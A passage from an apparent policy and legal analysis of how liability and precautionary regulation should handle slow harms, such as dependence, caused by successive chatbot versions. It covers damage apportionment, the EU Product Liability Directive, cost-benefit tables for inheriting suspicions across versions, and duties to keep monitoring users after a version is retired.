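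A would pay 50,000 and B and C 25,000 each if damages were divided by months of use, as under Barker. But the amount of use per month can vary widely, and a usage log makes it possible to account for this. Suppose the log shows that the person used A for 5 hours a week, B for 10 and C for 20. Multiplying months by weekly hours gives 60 for A, 60 for B and 120 for C, so A and B would pay 25,000 each and C 50,000.

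Timing can change the result again. If evidence shows that this harm takes at least nine months to appear, use in the last nine months cannot have contributed. That leaves A's 12 months and B's first 3 months. If damages are split by months of use, A would pay 80,000, B 20,000 and C nothing.

This method suits Nadia's loss of writing skill better than it suits a sudden crisis. Skill can decline a little with every letter that someone else writes, so it makes sense to divide the loss. A suicide or a psychotic breakdown can't be divided that way, even if many months led up to it.

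### One loss under each rule

The table compares the rules using the original figures, before any nine-month lag. The last column shows how much the claimant could collect if A had gone bankrupt.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Claimant collects if A is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Market share | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Increased risk, divided (Barker) | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
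| Increased risk, full sum from any company (2006 Act) | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Last injurious exposure | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Time on the risk, by months | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Time on the risk, by hours | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 |

For the 2006 Act, the table shows what each company pays after they have settled up among themselves. If A were bankrupt, B and C would each end up paying 50,000.

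C's bill ranges from nothing to 100,000 on the same facts, depending on the rule. The figures reflect choices about who should bear the uncertainty, not estimates of how much harm C did, so an expert who reports that C was "25 percent responsible" should say which rule produced the number.

### The new EU rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless.

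The Directive covers software however the company supplies it, including through the cloud, which largely removes the argument that a chatbot is only a service. A company could still argue that a bad reply is information, not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old law that wrong advice in a health column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot whose design fosters dependence seems different from a newspaper with one wrong sentence, but no court has decided the point under the new rules.

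| Subject | What the Directive provides | Effect on a case involving several versions |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | A company stays liable for defects that come from updates under its control, or from failing to supply a necessary safety update | It cannot escape by showing that the original release was safe |
| Better versions | A product is not defective merely because a better one exists | A safer successor does not by itself prove that the old version was defective |
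| State of knowledge | A company can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect | The argument has to cover the whole time the product was under its control |
| Evidence | If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has | Claimants can seek version logs and test results |
| Presumption of defect | Courts presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence | Withholding a log becomes risky |
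| Presumption of causation | Courts presume a causal link if proof is excessively difficult for technical or scientific reasons and the claimant shows that the link is likely | A claimant may not need to explain exactly how a version caused the harm |
| Several companies | If more than one is liable for the same damage, the claimant can collect the full sum from any of them | The companies have to divide the cost among themselves |

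Companies can rebut these presumptions. The duty to disclose also covers only evidence a company has, so a company that never recorded which version wrote each reply may be better placed than one that did. Courts could reduce that advantage by treating missing logs as a reason to find proof excessively difficult.

The Directive does not include a rule like Fairchild. A claimant who used three chatbots still has to establish that each company is liable before collecting the full sum from one of them. If the probabilities of a link with companies A, B and C are 50, 25 and 25 percent, the claimant would find it hard to argue that a link with B or C is likely. National courts will have to decide whether their own rules on multiple causes fill the gap.

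Much of what happened to Nadia would fall outside the Directive even if she lived in the EU. The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health, along with some losses of property and data. A diagnosed disorder could qualify, but a weaker writing style or a hardened opinion of her sister would not. The Directive also doesn't apply to the versions she used, because they came out too early. The 1985 law still governs them, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software.

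For every chatbot launched before December 2026, the starting date raises the question of whether a new model makes it a new product. If ChatGPT is one continuous product, it has been on the market since 2022 and the old law might still apply to it. If a new model makes it a new product, the new law applies from that model onwards. The Directive's preamble suggests that a new model can have this effect, because it treats software that an update has substantially modified as entering the market on the date of the change. A modification can be substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Replacing GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 might well qualify, while new instructions about generating images probably would not.

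The same distinction affects the time limits. A claimant has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product entered the market or was last substantially modified. If an injury developed too slowly to appear within those ten years, the limit is 25 years. For a version released in February 2027, the ten-year and 25-year limits would fall in February 2037 and February 2052.

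Most of the harms considered here appear within a few years, so the three-year limit will usually matter more than the 25-year one. That limit may start to run before a person knows which version was responsible. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in Jolly v. Eli Lilly (1988), another DES case. It held that the time to sue had started when the claimant suspected wrongdoing, even though she did not know which company had made the pills. Someone who suspects that a chatbot harmed them therefore has reason to get legal advice before identifying the version.

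EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. A person generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, so if a country misses the deadline, a claimant there may have to wait for the national law or argue that judges should interpret existing law to match the Directive. The national laws should be similar, because countries can't make the rules stricter or weaker except where the Directive allows it. One exception lets countries, within limits, hold companies liable for defects that nobody could have discovered. That choice could decide many claims about slow harms, since a company will often argue that no one knew of the danger when it released the version.

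## Deciding what to do before the evidence is complete

A chatbot version is often gone before a year-long study of it can finish, so companies and regulators have to respond to a suspected harm before anyone knows whether it is real. They may burden a harmless version or let a harmful one continue.

### The case for acting earlier

Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, argue that digital products now change too fast for science to assess their effects. Orben's university, Cambridge, summarises the problem as a cycle in which companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to outside scientists, who lack money and data. Causal evidence then arrives too late for governments to act on it, which gives companies even less reason to pay for research.

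Grants also come late. In Nature's *The fight to keep big tech in check* (2025), Orben writes that funders respond only once concern about a technology is high, and that collecting good long-term data then takes years. By contrast, TikTok gained 17.7 million monthly users in the UK within two years of its launch there.

Orben and Matias propose a lower first threshold, "minimum viable evidence", at which researchers and policymakers could start testing remedies before anyone had proved that the product causes harm. Panels of experts, affected people or members of the public could set it. The threshold would fall further if a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret.

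Suppose several hundred people report that a chatbot has made them dependent. A panel could ask the company to run a six-month trial in which half the volunteers use a less flattering variant. If those volunteers become less dependent than the others, the company has a remedy and knows that flattery contributes to the harm. If the two groups do not differ, the company has avoided imposing a useless remedy on everyone.

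Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* proposes a public register of suspected harms, which would alert scientists and companies to possible harms without confirming them. Designs would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in. The idea comes from chemical safety, where independent bodies rank substances by their potential for harm.

Company duties could grow with the evidence in the same way, as DuPont's did under a settlement over PFOA, an industrial chemical that had contaminated drinking water around one of its plants in West Virginia. In 2005, while the link between PFOA and disease was still uncertain, DuPont agreed to pay for research by three independent epidemiologists. It also agreed to fund up to $235 million of medical monitoring if they found a probable link. By 2012 they had found probable links with six conditions, so DuPont had to fund the monitoring too.

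### How weak evidence can mislead

Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, show that official advice can differ greatly from the research behind it. They compared three American bodies' reports on social media and teenagers' mental health. The reports cited similar kinds of research, but less than 1 percent of their sources overlapped. The US Surgeon General's office recommended further limits on children's access, while the National Academies found that the evidence did not show harm across the whole population.

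Some citations did not support the claims attached to them. The American Psychological Association warned that young people struggle with a lack of time limits on social media, but the studies it cited were about laptops distracting students in class. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski warn that policies based on overstated evidence can fail, cause harm of their own and damage trust in science. Strict age limits, for example, could cut off young people who benefit from contact online.

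A chatbot register would run the same risk, because journalists could easily report an entry on a "bad if true" list as a finding. Even careful reviews can cause alarm if readers miss the caveats. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) deliberately searched for evidence of harm and warns that its results describe the upper end of the possible damage. Most of the AI research it found consisted of single-session studies, one-off surveys or theory.

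Removing a product can hurt people too. Some of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed used chatbots because they had lost access to therapy, and Replika users were distressed when the company changed their companions overnight.

These objections count more against bans and alarming headlines than against small trials. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski accept that governments have to act on incomplete information, and ask them to be honest about how incomplete it is. Orben is also cautious, and describes in her Nature column how she told a room of worried parents that the evidence did not show social media to be the main driver of children's worsening mental health. Someone can hold that view and still want to test remedies now, because justifying a trial takes less evidence than reaching a verdict on the cause. A register should therefore state the evidence for each entry and what finding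 would remove it.

### A clean record or an inherited suspicion

Investigators need a starting assumption about each new version. Under a clean-record rule, the version starts with no suspected harms, and investigators have to build a new case against it. Under an inheritance rule, it inherits its predecessor's suspected harms, and any conditions attached to them, until tests show a relevant difference.

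The FDA applied a form of inheritance in 2021, after a large trial found that the arthritis drug Xeljanz carried higher risks of serious heart problems, cancer, blood clots and death than anti-TNF drugs. The agency required warnings for Xeljanz and also for Olumiant and Rinvoq, two arthritis drugs from other companies, because they act on the body in the same way. Nobody had studied either of those two in a similar trial. All three drugs stayed on the market, although the FDA restricted who should take them.

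Pharmacologists know more about how those drugs work than anyone knows about how chatbots foster dependence. A shared brand name is a poor guide to behaviour, so suspicion should extend to models that share the suspected cause. If investigators suspect a memory feature, they should also suspect any successor that keeps it, and arguably a rival's chatbot with a similar one.

The two rules can lead to different decisions about the same release. Suppose a company wants to move a million people from version A to version B. Early studies suggest a 50 percent chance that A makes some people dependent. If A does, there is an 80 percent chance that B does too, because B keeps A's memory and tone. The chance that B is harmful is therefore 40 percent, assuming it brings no new dangers.

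If B is harmful, it will cause 5,000 cases of dependence in a year, a loss of 20 million at 4,000 per case. Under the inheritance rule, B launches with the conditions already attached to A: a less flattering default and regular user surveys. These would prevent half the cases and cost 3 million, including the loss to people who prefer the original tone. The company could instead remove the memory feature, which would prevent every case but cost users 12 million in lost benefits.

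| Cost in millions | If B is harmful (40%) | If B is harmless (60%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record, no conditions | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| Inherited conditions | 13 | 3 | 7 |
| Memory removed | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Wrongly giving B a clean record costs 7 million more than imposing the conditions, while wrongly imposing them costs 3 million. The conditions are worthwhile when

probability of harm × loss they would prevent > cost of the conditions

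A suspicion can be strong enough to justify a cheap precaution but far too weak to justify an expensive one. If a precaution costs 3 million and would prevent a loss of 10 million, it is worth taking when the probability that the suspicion is correct is above 30 percent. Removing the memory feature would be better than the lighter conditions only if that probability were above 90 percent.

Now suppose comparability tests show that B flatters people much less than A did, and this reduces the chance that B shares A's harm from 80 to 20 percent. B's overall probability of harm then falls to 10 percent. The expected cost is 2 million with a clean record and 4 million with the conditions, so the conditions should end. The October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant sharply improved its emotional-reliance score, a change large enough to prompt such a review.

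Exaggerated evidence can also reverse the decision. If B's real chance of being harmful was 20 percent and a misleading report made it look like 40 percent, the company would adopt conditions with an expected cost of 5 million. With accurate evidence, it would have chosen an option with an expected cost of 4 million.

The answer also depends on a value judgement. If each case counts for 2,000 instead of 4,000, the clean record becomes the better choice at a probability of 40 percent. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, examine the argument that scientists should weigh the social costs of errors when they decide how much evidence is enough. For chatbots, it seems better for researchers to estimate the probability and for a publicly accountable body to decide how much a case of dependence matters.

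The rules also give companies different incentives. With a new default model every 63 days, a clean-record rule would clear suspicions almost six times a year, so a company could avoid a slow investigation by keeping to its usual release schedule. Under inheritance, suspicions would carry over to each new version, so the company could not avoid investigation this way and would benefit from showing that the new version is safer.

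Carrying evidence over from one version to the next could discourage a company from studying the first, since a bad result would count against every successor. Orben and Matias's sliding threshold would help, because a company that avoided research would face action on weaker evidence. Favourable evidence should carry over on the same terms as unfavourable evidence. Otherwise suspicions would keep accumulating across versions, including some that arose by chance.

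For these reasons, inheritance seems the better default for slow harms, provided that the conditions impose little burden and have a review date. It is a poor basis for banning a version that nobody has studied.

### Duties that outlast a version

Inherited obligations apply to the next version, but people harmed by the old one may still need attention after it is retired. Existing rules only partly address this need.

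Since 2007, US law has let the FDA order a company to study a drug's safety after approval. The FDA required the Xeljanz trial under this law when it approved the drug in 2012, and the trial followed 4,362 patients for a median of four years. A voluntary study might not have run that long.

Xeljanz was still on sale when the results arrived, but a chatbot version would have been retired by then. The FDA can release a company from a study that is no longer feasible or useful. A similar rule for chatbots would need to prevent companies from ending a study of a version's users just because they had retired that version.

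European law has a comparable gap. The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires a company to run a risk management system for each medicine and keep checking for new risks. But once a medicine loses its licence, European guidance only encourages the company to keep collecting reports of side effects, according to the Icelandic Medicines Agency's *How long is there an obligation to continue collection and submission* (2021).

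**Monitoring plans under the EU AI Act.** Article 72 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans.

It is unclear whom Article 72, the article on monitoring, binds today. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the main high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems* lists Article 72 as applying to AI built into regulated products since 2 August 2026. The delay covers the chapter that defines high-risk systems but not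 Article 72.

Once the rules apply, providers must keep their technical documents, including the monitoring plan, for ten years after launch, but must keep automatic logs for only at least six months. On the earlier hypothetical curve with a median onset of 12 months, 16 percent of eventual cases appear within six months of first use. A provider could therefore delete the records needed to attribute slow harms while still keeping its plan for finding them.

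Most general chatbots fall outside the high-risk category, but the July amendments now let the EU's AI Office order companies such as OpenAI to keep data needed to check whether they comply with the Act. Such an order could preserve version logs only if they are relevant to a duty in the Act.

Once the FDA has approved a maker's plan for changing and testing a medical AI device, the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new application. The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn.

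A chatbot company could use such a plan to commit itself before it knows how an update will turn out. For example, it could promise to restore the previous version if users' dependence scores rose by more than 0.1, and to survey each version's users for a year after that version is retired. The second promise matters more for slow harms, and standard change plans don't require it. Monitoring is also uncommon. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a finding that only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after release.

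**Follow-up of former users.** The most direct solution is to make companies responsible for tracking a version's users after it is retired. Before retiring a version, a company would ask a sample of its users for permission to contact them later. It would also preserve records of which versions they had used and pay an independent body to survey them for several years. The body should receive the money at the start so that the surveys can continue if the company loses interest or fails. Orben has called for governments and companies to jointly fund long-term research centres, and such a centre could run the surveys. The surveys should also include people who used other versions, to provide a comparison group.

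### Monitoring by age group

Williams and Scurrell adapt drug safety monitoring to users' stages of life. They argue that companies test AI as if every user were a typical adult. They divide people into six age groups, from early childhood to 65 and over. For each group, they consider how well its members understand what the AI is, how easily they can stop using it, whether they are still learning the skills it replaces, how serious their decisions are, and how likely the AI is to displace human company.

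Outside evaluators would first test a system with simulated users of different ages. Experts such as child psychologists and specialists in ageing would then investigate any problems. After release, monitors would compare each age group with its own usual pattern, because an overall average can hide a change in one group. If teenagers make up a tenth of users and their rate of dependence doubles from 2 to 4 percent while everyone else's stays at 2 percent, the overall rate rises only to 2.2 percent.

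This is a sensible addition to monitoring by version, but it needs far more data. Repeating the earlier comparison between dependence rates of 2 and 3 percent in each of six age groups would take about 23,000 people per version. Companies would also need to know their users' ages. Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that nobody has validated their five traits as measures, and that differences between age groups may reflect generation rather than age.

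The scheme could overlook people like Nadia. For adults aged 26 to 64, it treats only the seriousness of their decisions as an elevated risk. It would track their ability to work unaided, which might catch her loss of writing skill, but it gives little priority to dependence at that age. It would also escalate reports to regulators by severity rather than number, which works better for a teenager in crisis than for thousands of adults who slowly see less of their friends. Williams and Scurrell do recommend that regulators add up minor signals, and detecting slow harms would depend on that recommendation.

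### Matching the response to the evidence

The release decision suggests a general rule that weak evidence can justify easy, reversible steps, but more burdensome steps need stronger evidence. The table applies this rule to a moderate harm such as dependence. If a suspected harm could kill people, each response should begin on weaker evidence than it would for a moderate harm. All conditions placed on one version also apply to the next if it shares the suspected cause. Legal liability is a separate question.

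| Strength of evidence | Proportionate action | When to ease it |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible cause, but no sign of harm | Log versions and measure a sample of users before and after launch | The suspected feature is gone and follow-up has ended |
| A signal in reports, or a worse early marker | Add the harm to a public register, preserve records and test a remedy on volunteers | A study large enough to find a relevant harm finds none |
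| A randomised effect on an early marker, or several long studies that agree | Tell users, make the milder setting the default and follow people for at least a year | A new version passes comparability tests, or the marker fails to predict harm |
| Good causal evidence of lasting harm | Redesign or restrict the feature, and fund follow-up and help for former users | The redesign works in a trial; follow-up of former users continues |
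| Good causal evidence of serious harm that no redesign has fixed | Withdraw the version with notice and support, and keep its weights, settings and logs | A changed version shows in a trial that it avoids the harm |
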